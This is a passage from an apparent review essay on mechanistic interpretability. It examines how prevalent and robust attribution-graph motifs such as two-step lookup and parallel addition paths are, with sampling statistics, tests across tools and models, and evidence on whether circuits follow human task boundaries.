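Such collections are better suited to showing that a pattern is possible, which takes only one graph. They also let researchers measure how much labels differ when several people have annotated the same prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues already have a better sample for estimating prevalence, though they didn't count motifs in it. To evaluate their graphs, they drew 260 "random but nontrivial" tokens from a large collection of text, excluding books, and measured properties such as path length and completeness. The prompts include a fragment of a patent about an optical fibre and a piece of film dialogue. Nobody chose them in the hope of finding a particular mechanism, but the filters exclude tokens that the model predicts wrongly or with high confidence.

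### How large a sample would a survey need?

Suppose researchers check 300 random graphs for a motif and find none. If the motif's true prevalence is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^300

If a motif occurs in 1% of graphs, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no examples of it. Researchers who find none in such a sample can therefore rule out a prevalence above 1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit for n graphs without the motif is roughly 3/n. For 1,000 graphs, the limit is about 0.3%. The approximation is less accurate for ten graphs, but the exact limit is 26%, so researchers would learn little about a motif's rarity from not finding it in ten random graphs.

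This calculation assumes that the graphs are independent. Patel and colleagues allowed up to five prompts per article, and prompts from the same article may activate similar mechanisms. If there were five prompts from every article, and prompts from the same article had a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size would be 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 556 independent prompts.

The limit also assumes that the method never misses the motif. The same pipeline found the intermediate step on 97 of 100 questions about capitals, so the limit would hardly change for mechanisms detected that reliably. For addition, at most 12 of about 200 graphs had a label that named a mechanism. If the model used such a mechanism on every problem, the detection rate was at most about 6%. At a 6% rate, finding no examples of a motif in 300 graphs would rule out only a prevalence above about 17%.

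False alarms make a motif look more common than it is. If 1% of graphs contain a motif and the method also reports it in 5% of the graphs without it, 1,000 graphs will produce about ten true reports and 50 false ones, for an apparent prevalence of 6%.

Unreadable graphs could add more uncertainty than either kind of error. Suppose only a quarter of the 300 graphs are clear enough to interpret, in line with Lindsey and colleagues' experience, and 30 of those 75 contain a motif. The motif then appears in 40% of the readable graphs, but its prevalence across the whole sample could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the unreadable graphs contain it, to 85%, if all of them do. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range much. Researchers would need better tools, or a way to test for the motif without reading the graph.

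Researchers could also use a survey to estimate how many motifs they have yet to discover. Suppose 12 types of motif each appear only once in a survey of 200 graphs, all in different graphs. The chance that a graph picked at random from the 200 contains a type found in none of the others is 12/200, or 6%. This is also a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next graph will contain a new type. The method is known as Good-Turing estimation, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

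The number of common motifs doesn't affect this estimate. If every type in the survey had appeared at least ten times, the estimated chance of finding a new one would be close to zero. Broad definitions lower the estimate by merging rare types, so researchers have to settle their definitions before they count. They can't make such an estimate from the 2025 list of common patterns, because it doesn't record how often each pattern appeared.

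### Designing a better survey

Researchers need to state a survey's sampling frame, which is the full set of texts and token positions they could draw from. Wikipedia or a sample of conversations with an assistant would work, but the results would apply only to that kind of text. Researchers could draw tokens at random and record easy words, wrong predictions and function words as separate groups instead of discarding them. They could then sample more from the groups of greatest interest and weight the results by each group's share of the text.

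They should also decide in advance what counts as each motif. For two-step lookup, the criteria might require an intermediate concept that the prompt doesn't state, edges linking it to the prompt and the answer, and an intervention that redirects the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say they did not formally preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison, and a strict list of hypotheses would have worked against their aim of open-ended discovery.

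Preregistration allows such exploration, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers only need to label it as exploratory. The paper also answers the objection that preregistration is pointless when experiments are cheap, by noting that reviews of existing studies cost almost nothing to rerun and researchers now widely endorse registering them. The same argument applies to automatic labelling, because at a few cents per graph a team could try many thresholds and instructions until a motif looked common. Preregistration wouldn't fully prevent this, since a team could explore first and register only the version that worked. Drawing the final sample after registration would help, because the team couldn't have tuned its method on those graphs.

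Several annotators should label each graph without knowing what the others found or what result the team expects. The sample should also include graphs for questions about capitals, to measure how often annotators miss a known intermediate step, and graphs with shuffled labels, to measure how often they see a motif that isn't there.

The percentage of graphs on which annotators agree can mislead when a motif is rare. If two annotators each report the motif in 10% of graphs at random, they will agree on 82% of graphs by chance, mostly because neither reports it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieve. If they actually agree on 90% of graphs, kappa is only (90 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.44.

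*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, shows how to report a sample's limits. In its first audit, one person coded ten deliberately chosen papers, and the paper states that this sample doesn't estimate prevalence. A later extension covered 30 papers with two human coders.

A survey should report the result for every prompt it sampled, even when annotators couldn't interpret the graph or an intervention failed. It should also report how much of the total influence on the output passes through each motif, because a motif can be common but unimportant, for example if it appears in half of all graphs but carries 2% of the influence in each.

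### What an existence proof covers

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, evidence that particular mechanisms operate in certain contexts, so they could reply that the studies were never meant as a survey. They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. They also compare their tools to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible.

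This is a good reply to the objection that the examples are unrepresentative. One well-tested couplet is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan ahead. Patel and colleagues likewise treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses, which can come from any source.

The reply doesn't cover claims about frequency. In the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally and that parallel mechanisms are the rule. Both may be true, but a collection of successful examples can't establish how common either one is.

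Selection can also weaken an existence proof, because a team that tries enough prompts will find some that pass a weak test by chance. At the rates Birardi and Paulo found for random features, 100 attempts would produce, on average, less than one false success for state capitals and seven or eight for company founders. A single successful swap is therefore strong evidence of a mechanism for state capitals, but much weaker evidence for company founders unless the researchers also report how many prompts they tried.

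## Do the motifs survive a change of tool, setting or model?

Even a careful survey would count motifs in graphs from one tool at one setting, and usually from one model. If a motif disappears when researchers change the tool, the original tool may have produced it.

How a motif is defined limits which changes it can survive. If researchers prune a graph differently or reword a prompt, they can check whether the same features reappear. A new transcoder or a different model has a new set of features, so researchers can compare only how the features behave and connect.

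### Changing the units

Patel and colleagues compared per-layer transcoder features with raw MLP neurons, using Gemma-2-2B, the same 100 questions about capitals and the same labelling instructions for both. The language model that did the labelling placed 60.2% of the transcoder features in supernodes but only 21.6% of the neurons, which suggests that many neurons have no single describable meaning. The team kept about 150 neurons per graph, compared with about 45 transcoder features, so that similar numbers of each would end up in supernodes.

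At least one intermediate step disappeared in the switch from transcoders to neurons. On the question about the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a Vermont supernode, but the neuron graph didn't. Many neurons may still have represented Vermont together without it appearing in any single neuron's description. The neuron graph for Wilmington also lacked the supernodes for Philadelphia and New Jersey, but neither was a step towards the answer.

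Arora and colleagues got a more favourable result for neurons, although they also changed the model. They traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from "Dallas" to "say Austin". But they already knew which groups to look for, and they left out more than 90% of the influential neurons. Some of the 23 also fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

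Interventions make the match more convincing. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" neurons led it to name other state capitals. The team also rescaled a single "say a capital" neuron to between zero and twice its normal activity on 50 such questions, and for most of them this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This rescaling is much smaller than the interventions in the Haiku experiments.

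The two results are compatible because a circuit can be small even if most of its neurons are hard to describe. In another test by Arora and colleagues, about 200 neurons were enough to almost perfectly reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects.

Ameisen and colleagues ranked cross-layer transcoders above per-layer ones, and both well above neurons, for accuracy, sparsity and interpretability. However, they set weakly active neurons to zero in that comparison. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison omits the simplest baseline, applying the same tracing method to all the neurons.

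The type of transcoder also affects how far back a trace reaches. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens in a cross-layer graph. In a per-layer graph, only 37% did, and error nodes accounted for the rest. Per-layer graphs have longer chains, with more points where a missing feature can end the trace, so they are more likely to lose the first hop of a lookup.

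In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If the original model works this way, going from city to country is less of a one-way step than the cross-layer graph suggests.

The parallel paths that models use for addition have the broadest support. Nikankin and colleagues, as Ameisen and colleagues note, had already studied neurons and described addition as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules about the size of a sum and its remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the model's overall representation of numbers and also found separate signals for size and remainders. The accounts differ in detail. For example, features for numbers that start with 95 don't fit the repeating patterns that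 Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

### Changing the pruning settings

Researchers prune attribution graphs to very different sizes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.85 for edges, then selects the 200 to 700 most influential features. Patel and colleagues pruned their 100 graphs about capitals much more strictly, but 99 still contained features for the right state or country. The intermediate concept survives strict pruning, at least on prompts written to require it.

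Its connections may be less robust. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned one graph under many settings and gave each edge e a stability score:

s(e) = number of settings that keep e / total number of settings

Edges with a score of 1 form the core, those scoring at least 0.5 but below 1 are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. The settings must not be nested, because if each one kept everything that a stricter one kept, the core would be the strictest graph. Parekh therefore combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and vice versa.

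The main test used nine settings on 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. On average, the edges kept by two settings had a Jaccard overlap of only about a third. The core was about one-fortieth the size of the set of edges that any setting kept, but it held 81% of the full graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Two published graphs can therefore look very different and still share the strongest connections.

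Parekh also copied the activity of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer. On 20 prompts, this moved the output 57% as far towards the other answer as copying every node that any setting kept did. Copying the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far. The core carries much of the mechanism, but a substantial part lies outside it.

A high stability score partly reflects an edge's strength. In a test with 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had an average influence about 70 times that of edges that survived only one. The score correlated only weakly with the effect of removing an edge (rank correlation 0.29). Invented scores for the Dallas graph show how a real motif could fail this test.

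| Edge | Settings that keep it | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | Contingent |
| Texas → "say Austin" | 9 of 9 | 1 | Core |
| Dallas → "say Austin" | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | Noise |

The core contains only half of the two-step path, and the shortcut counts as noise although it contributes to the answer. To test a motif, a researcher would have to count the settings that keep all of its edges. Parekh scored each edge separately, and only on short factual prompts.

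Another setting is the layer at which a trace ends. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* compares graphs that end at neighbouring layers for the same prompt. Their Jaccard overlap was low in early layers but stayed at about 0.9 from layers 8 to 12 onwards. High overlap is unsurprising because neighbouring layers receive nearly the same residual stream. The measurements also come from one representative prompt per concept.

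### Rewording the prompt

That study also found features that recur across prompts, but testing the effect of wording requires keeping the question the same. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single polite, random or insulting word, such as "please", "banana" or "idiot", to the end of each of 900 questions. They traced graphs in three small open models and distinguished core nodes from variant nodes, which are sensitive to the added word. The added words made variant nodes more active and influential and core nodes less so, and more toxic words caused a larger shift.

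This is weak evidence that any motif survives rewording. The labels reflect how sensitive the nodes are, so a stable core exists partly by definition, and even the core lost influence. A word at the end also changes the position from which the model answers, where much of a graph's computation takes place.

The effect of tone is hard to separate from the effect of an unexpected word. Highly toxic words lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by 36% relative to the original questions, and random words lowered it by almost exactly as much. When the models could answer freely instead of in one token, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

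*Circuit-Diff* (2026), which describes a method for locating factual knowledge in attribution graphs, uses rewording as a filter. The method holds a fact fixed, varies the phrasing and gives each feature one score per phrasing. It discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings, then combines the scores Φ of each remaining feature over m phrasings:

combined score = ((Φ₁^ρ + … + Φₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

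With ρ = 1/2, the result favors features that matter on many phrasings, while ρ = 2 favors features with a high peak on any one of them. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With ρ = 1/2, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.25. With ρ = 2, the first still gets 1 but the second gets 2. So when a transcoder splits a concept into narrow features, ρ = 1/2 will rank them low even if the concept matters on every phrasing. The filter also makes the surviving features look consistent by construction, because it would remove any feature whose role changes with the phrasing.

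### Changing the model or its training

Ameisen and colleagues cite *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges and colleagues, for the finding that many circuit analyses hold across training and scale. The 2024 paper predates the 2025 list of motifs, so it doesn't settle whether those motifs are equally consistent.

Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and their 18-layer research model. The smaller model's features were less precise, and it solved 98.6% of the problems, compared with 100% for Haiku. The team trained a separate transcoder for each model, so some of the imprecision could come from the transcoder.

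Two-step lookup appears in Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it doesn't depend on one company's models. The studies of articles and rhymes found that planning varies more from model to model. Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia suggests that model family can matter too.

Evidence about training stages is more limited. Nainani and colleagues saw signs of planning in code both before and after instruction tuning, and Ferrando and colleagues found their entity features in base models. Neither study compared more than two stages. Tracing a motif through many saved versions of a model would show when it forms. Using raw neurons would make this easier because, as Arora and colleagues point out, applying learned features throughout training takes extra computation.

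### What frozen attention hides

The neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues freeze attention, as standard transcoder graphs do, so agreement between the two doesn't rule out errors caused by freezing attention.

An attention head selects earlier positions by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, then copies information from the positions it selects. These graphs omit only the selection. In the multiple-choice question about World War II, the missing part involves three features that appear to mark the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by investigating further, and interventions showed that they were crucial.

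Freezing attention can therefore hide any motif that works by directing attention. Examples include copying a name from earlier in the text, finding a rhyme in the previous line, and declining to answer because the model attends less to an unfamiliar name.

It could also create a false shortcut. The edge from Dallas to "say Austin" includes information that attention heads carry directly between the two. If Texas features on the word "Dallas" made those heads attend to that word, the edge would depend on Texas even though the graph shows it bypassing Texas. There is no direct evidence that this happens in the Dallas graph. Researchers could check by suppressing the Texas features while letting attention change, then measuring how much information still reaches "say Austin" from Dallas.

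Explaining attention is harder than explaining an ordinary edge, because each attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads.

### Where the replacement model departs from the original

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's output while computing it differently. To measure the difference, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects at each later layer. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), and the mismatch grew over later layers.

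Larger transcoders matched the direction of the effects slightly less well and their size much less well, so adding features doesn't solve the problem. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction about as well as cross-layer ones. Using raw neurons avoids the need for a learned substitute, but Arora and colleagues still use linear approximations to calculate the graph's edges.

Motifs that span many layers are the most likely to differ between the replacement model and the original. A claim that one feature activates another a layer or two later is fairly safe, but a claim about a complete path from an unfamiliar name to an apology is less so. The replacement model could create a chain that the original doesn't use, or hide a real one, such as the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features. The risk is greater on unusual prompts, because a transcoder that matches the original model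 on its training text may not match it on other text.

Interventions on the original model can show that a chain is false. But Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention during their interventions, so those tests couldn't detect effects that depend on changes in attention.

### Which motifs have passed which tests?

In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies described so far isolates that change for the motif.

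| Motif | Units | Pruning | Wording | Model | Training stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step lookup | Held for Dallas, with the model also changed; failed for Burlington | Intermediate concept held under strict pruning; edges untested | Untested | Held in three models | Untested |
| Parallel paths in addition | Held in broad outline | Untested | Some features held in other contexts | Held in two Anthropic models | Untested |
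| Planning a later word | Untested | Untested | Untested | Held for "an" in larger models; conflicting results for rhymes | Held for code in one model |
| Storing a rhyme plan on the line break | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed in 13 of 14 open models | Untested |
| Default-and-inhibit | Untested | Untested | Untested | Full circuit untested; one result in Gemma points against it | Untested |
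| Feedforward loops as the most over-represented pattern | Failed in 13 of 21 cross-layer graphs | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

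## Do the motifs follow or cross the boundaries of human tasks?

Researchers have found two-step lookup in three models, but most of the evidence comes from questions about capitals. A motif found on only one kind of question may just describe how models do that task. Motifs cross task boundaries only if two separate claims are true. Models must use several mechanisms for a single task, so that knowing the task isn't enough to tell how the model reached its answer, and they must also use the same mechanism for several tasks.

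Motifs fully cross the boundaries of human tasks only if a model uses different mechanisms within one task and also shares mechanisms between tasks. Either can be true without the other. A model could have three ways of naming capitals and use them for nothing else, which would only subdivide a human task. Or it could use a single lookup mechanism for all questions about capitals, founders and authors, which would only merge several tasks.

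### One task, several mechanisms

The most detailed evidence for the first claim comes from indirect object identification, a standard test in interpretability research. A model reads "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and should continue with "Kelly". Most earlier studies averaged over many such prompts to find one circuit for the task. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) instead traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly.

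They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The recipient is named second in the prompt about Jack and Kelly, and first in prompts with the other order, such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The team traced circuits in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

Unlike attribution graphs, these circuits have whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, with no transcoder features. The method starts from the components that directly affect the score of the correct name. For each attention head among them, it looks for a small set of incoming signals without which the head would no longer attend strongly to a particular token. A signal is what an earlier component writes along one direction that the head reads. The search then continues backwards from the components that sent the signals. The method explains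 why heads attend where they do, while Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, but it doesn't break MLP layers into readable parts. Transcoder graphs of the same prompts might fall into different groups.

Franco and colleagues clustered the circuits by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the overlap between two circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two families, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they showed a weak tendency to separate by name order, but several clusters mixed both orders and different wordings.

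The table shows how far apart circuits in the same group were, relative to the average for all prompts. A value of 1 means the grouping makes no difference.

| Model | Same name order | Same wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.96–0.98 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.98–0.99 | 0.78–0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.98–1.00 | 0.94–0.99 |

The families are only loosely separated. Assuming the two name orders are equally common, GPT-2 circuits from different orders are only about 6% further apart than circuits from the same order. The same calculation for wording gives about 7%, so wording also matters in GPT-2, even though name order produces the clearest split.

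Part of the distance also comes from the circuits' difference in size. GPT-2's circuits averaged 171 parts for one wording and 290 for another. Even if a circuit of 171 parts lay entirely inside one of 290, their overlap would be only 0.59.

The grouping depends on how finely the circuits are described. When the team listed only attention heads and MLP layers, circuits for different prompts looked much more alike. The groups became clearer when the team added the connections between these parts, and clearest when it also specified which signal each connection carried. The models therefore often use the same parts on different prompts but pass different information between them. A researcher who compared only the parts could reasonably report a single circuit for the task.

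One attention head in GPT-2 copies the recipient's name to the output in both name orders, but quite different signals determine where it attends in each. When the recipient, Kelly, is the second name, four earlier heads mark her name as the second item in a pair, and another head writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt. This head matches the two signals and copies "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, this method can't work, and GPT-2 relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

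This account is based on one representative circuit for each name order, and a language model wrote the signal descriptions. By the team's statistical test, 63% of GPT-2's signals had a description that fitted them better than random text. Researchers could test whether these are two mechanisms by inserting the "second item" signal on the first name and checking whether the model then copies that name.

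Other studies also find several mechanisms within a task. Gemma-2-2B planned on some of the programming problems that Nainani and colleagues tested and improvised on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should define circuits by mechanism because a model can use different mechanisms on examples of the same task. An average over the whole task can merge two mechanisms into a circuit that describes neither, and may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. But the paper's method groups examples by their attribution scores, so its results depend on the accuracy of those scores and on how the researchers choose the number of clusters.

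### Addition outside arithmetic

The best example of one mechanism used in several tasks is the feature Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add the 6 and the 9 in 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that this feature also activates on many passages that aren't arithmetic problems but still require adding a 6 and a 9.

One passage was a table of astronomical measurements. An observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. The graph for the citation contained five features also seen in simple addition problems, and others that represented when the journal was founded.

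In the citation example, the team also replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the model uses the feature in the citation and that it affects later steps as it does in arithmetic.

The search started from a feature and looked for passages that activate it, so it can't show how often the model adds numbers in ordinary text without using that feature. A fairer estimate would start from a random sample of passages that require a sum. The example also explains only the addition step, not how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition or identifies which numbers to add.

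A reused feature can also lead to different outputs. The model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 still promote the answer "9", as they do in a simple sum, but other features respond to the further step in the expression, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result.

### The same computation in different formats

People don't need to relearn arithmetic when a problem is written in words, but language models are much less consistent across formats. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey et al., 2026) tests 13 models on the same 2,000 problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. It defines the circuit for each model and format as the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores.

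| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the numeric and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of the same size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. But random neurons are a weak baseline, because some neurons probably help with any problem that ends in a number.

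For each problem written in words, the team added up the attribution scores of the numeric circuit's neurons. The model almost always got the answer wrong when the total was low, and was more likely to be right when it was high, though it still often failed. In English, correct answers relied significantly more on the numeric circuit in 12 of the 13 models. By directly changing the neurons' activity, the team confirmed that the neurons' causal contribution predicted success.

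These results give some support to both claims. The same neurons contribute to problems in digits and in words, so they cross a boundary that people might draw between formats. Within one format, they contribute much more to some problems than to others. The team cautions that its circuits are sets of neurons and don't show which algorithm the neurons carry out.

### Circuits shared between languages

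Lindsey and colleagues tested more directly whether the model shares computation between languages, using the prompts about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They divided the computation into an operation (finding the opposite), the word it applies to, and the output language, then changed one part at a time.

To change the operation, the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also taken from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that identify the language changed only the language of the answer. The synonym features had to be set unnaturally high, at six times their activity on the synonym prompt,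 though the swap began to work at about four times in all three languages.

The shared circuit's features for largeness often promote English words more strongly than French or Chinese ones, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the default output. The features for opposites seem to work partly by changing where the model attends, which the graph doesn't show.

Two other studies found partial sharing. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how models from five families match verbs to their subjects in 29 languages. Circuits were more alike between languages that visibly mark this agreement on the verb than in comparisons with languages that don't. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that circuits in the middle layers were mostly shared between languages, but circuits for words such as articles and prepositions were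 largely specific to one language.

The conference version of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by Franco and colleagues, compared indirect object prompts in four languages. The models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often language-specific.

Whether these motifs cross task boundaries depends on where people draw the boundaries. Finding an opposite in French and finding one in English could count as one task or two. Citations and addition problems are a clearer case, because few people would group them together.

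### Reused parts without a reused mechanism

The idea that models reuse parts across tasks predates attribution graphs. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Lan and colleagues found a subcircuit shared across tasks that involve continuing different kinds of sequence. In 2025, Mondorf and colleagues found overlapping circuits for similar text-editing operations and combined these circuits to perform more complex operations. All three teams took the shared parts as evidence of a shared algorithm.

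*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* challenges that inference by also comparing unrelated tasks, such as addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers overlapped heavily regardless of the task. With one attribution method, the average overlap between two tasks' circuits was 0.56. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. Many of the shared components therefore seem to be needed for almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six tasks' circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

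By contrast, circuits made of individual neurons hardly overlapped, except between the easy and hard versions of the same science test. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered the score on that task by 29.4 points more than disabling another task's circuit. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. A researcher can therefore make tasks look almost identical or almost unrelated by choosing larger or smaller units.

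Two tasks can also share parts just because they require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between two tasks with yes-or-no answers. The paper notes that its comparison can't separate shared processing of the evidence from shared processing of the answer.

A part of a model that matters for two tasks may function differently in each. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), an average of 73% of the attention heads that represented a task were the same under two styles of prompt, and these heads produced the same outputs under both. When different tasks shared a head, its outputs often differed between the tasks.

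Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this by keeping the information in the prompt fixed and changing only the question. Each prompt stated which connections existed among three points, A, B and C. One question was whether there was a path from A to C through B, and the other was whether A connected directly to C. The researchers slightly shifted the output of one attention head and measured the response in later parts of the model.

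In the smallest of the five models, changing the question more than doubled the head's effect on one later head and reversed the sign of its effect on another. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the same heads responded to different facts and influenced later heads differently when the model's internal activity was edited so that the model read a different fact from the one the instruction asked for.

Predicting a later head's response from its behaviour in the current context, rather than from an average over both contexts, reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. A head's role therefore changes with the task much more in Gemma than in Qwen. Finding the same head in two circuits is weak evidence of a shared motif unless the head also has matching effects in both.

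### Measuring how far tasks determine motifs

Examples can show that both claims are sometimes true, but not how closely motifs follow tasks overall. To measure that, researchers could label each graph in a sample with its motif M and its task T, then calculate how much knowing the task reduces uncertainty about the motif:

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

I(M;T) = H(M) − H(M|T)

Here p(m) is the share of graphs with motif m, and H(M) is the uncertainty about the motif, in bits. H(M|T) is the average uncertainty that remains once the task is known. The ratio I(M;T)/H(M) is 1 if the task determines the motif and 0 if knowing the task does not reduce the uncertainty about the motif.

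Suppose researchers label 100 graphs for each of four tasks, and every graph shows either lookup or planning, but not both. The table gives made-up counts of the lookup graphs for each task.

| Pattern | Capitals | Founders | Couplets | Code | I(M;T)/H(M) | I(M;T)/H(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task fixes the motif | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The task changes the odds | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
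| The task tells us nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, half of all graphs show lookup, so H(M) is 1 bit. When the split within each task is 80 to 20, the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits, so knowing the task removes 0.28 bits.

I(M;T)/H(M) is 1 whenever the task determines the motif, even if tasks share a motif, as capitals and founders share lookup. This ratio therefore tests only whether one task uses several motifs. To test whether one motif is used in several tasks, researchers can divide I(M;T) by H(T), the uncertainty about the task, which is 2 bits for four equally common tasks. That ratio is 1 if every motif belongs to a single task. For example, if each of the four tasks had two equally common motifs of its own, I(M;T)/H(M) would be 0.67 and I(M;T)/H(T) would be 1. Motifs cross task boundaries in both ways only if both ratios are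 below 1.

A low ratio can also result from bad labels. Suppose the task determines the motif, but annotators mislabel one graph in five. Only 80 of the 100 capitals graphs are then labeled as lookup, 20 couplet graphs are wrongly labeled as lookup, and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.28. If annotators label graphs by tossing a coin, the ratio falls to 0, just as it would if motifs were unrelated to tasks.

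Other choices can raise the ratio artificially. If annotators call one motif "find the state, then its capital", the label already contains the task. They should use labels that don't mention the subject, ideally without knowing which task a graph came from. Small samples can also raise the ratio by chance. With five equally common motifs, ten tasks and 200 graphs, random labels would give an average ratio of about 0.06, so researchers should compare their result with the ratio from shuffled labels.

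Because a low ratio is ambiguous, researchers also need to show that interventions transfer between tasks. If a motif is a shared mechanism, intervening on features identified in one task should predictably change the answer in another, and intervening on random features should not. The swap that changed 1995 to 1998 is such a test because the features came from arithmetic and the prompt was a citation.

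### What researchers have tested for the three main motifs

Researchers do not appear to have applied the information test to two-step lookup, planning or default-and-inhibit. Of the three, planning is the one for which they have come closest to testing transfer between tasks.

Patel and colleagues reported 97 successes out of 100 for two-step lookup, and Arora and colleagues analyzed it automatically, but both used only questions about capitals. With only one task, I(M;T) is 0 whatever the motifs are, so these results can't show whether lookup crosses task boundaries. Birardi and Paulo covered four kinds of fact but made each swap within a single kind, so their results don't show that the four share a mechanism.

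Of the three motifs, planning is the only one researchers have tested to see whether the same components matter in different tasks. In the one model tested, Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carried the rhyme contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question, so planning may play the same role in both tasks but rely on different mechanisms.

Researchers have only illustrative examples of the default-and-inhibit motif. They compared different kinds of refusal but did not trace the same suppressing features from one kind to another.

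## Do the categories belong to the model or to the people who describe it?

If researchers traced the same suppressing features from one kind of refusal to another, they would know that the model reuses those features, but they would still have chosen which outputs to explain and what to call the steps. A sceptic could therefore say that the motif is only a way of describing the model. Philosophers of science have long argued about the same problem in biology and neuroscience, and their work helps to separate the choices people make in describing a system from the facts about the system.

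### A mechanism is always a mechanism of something

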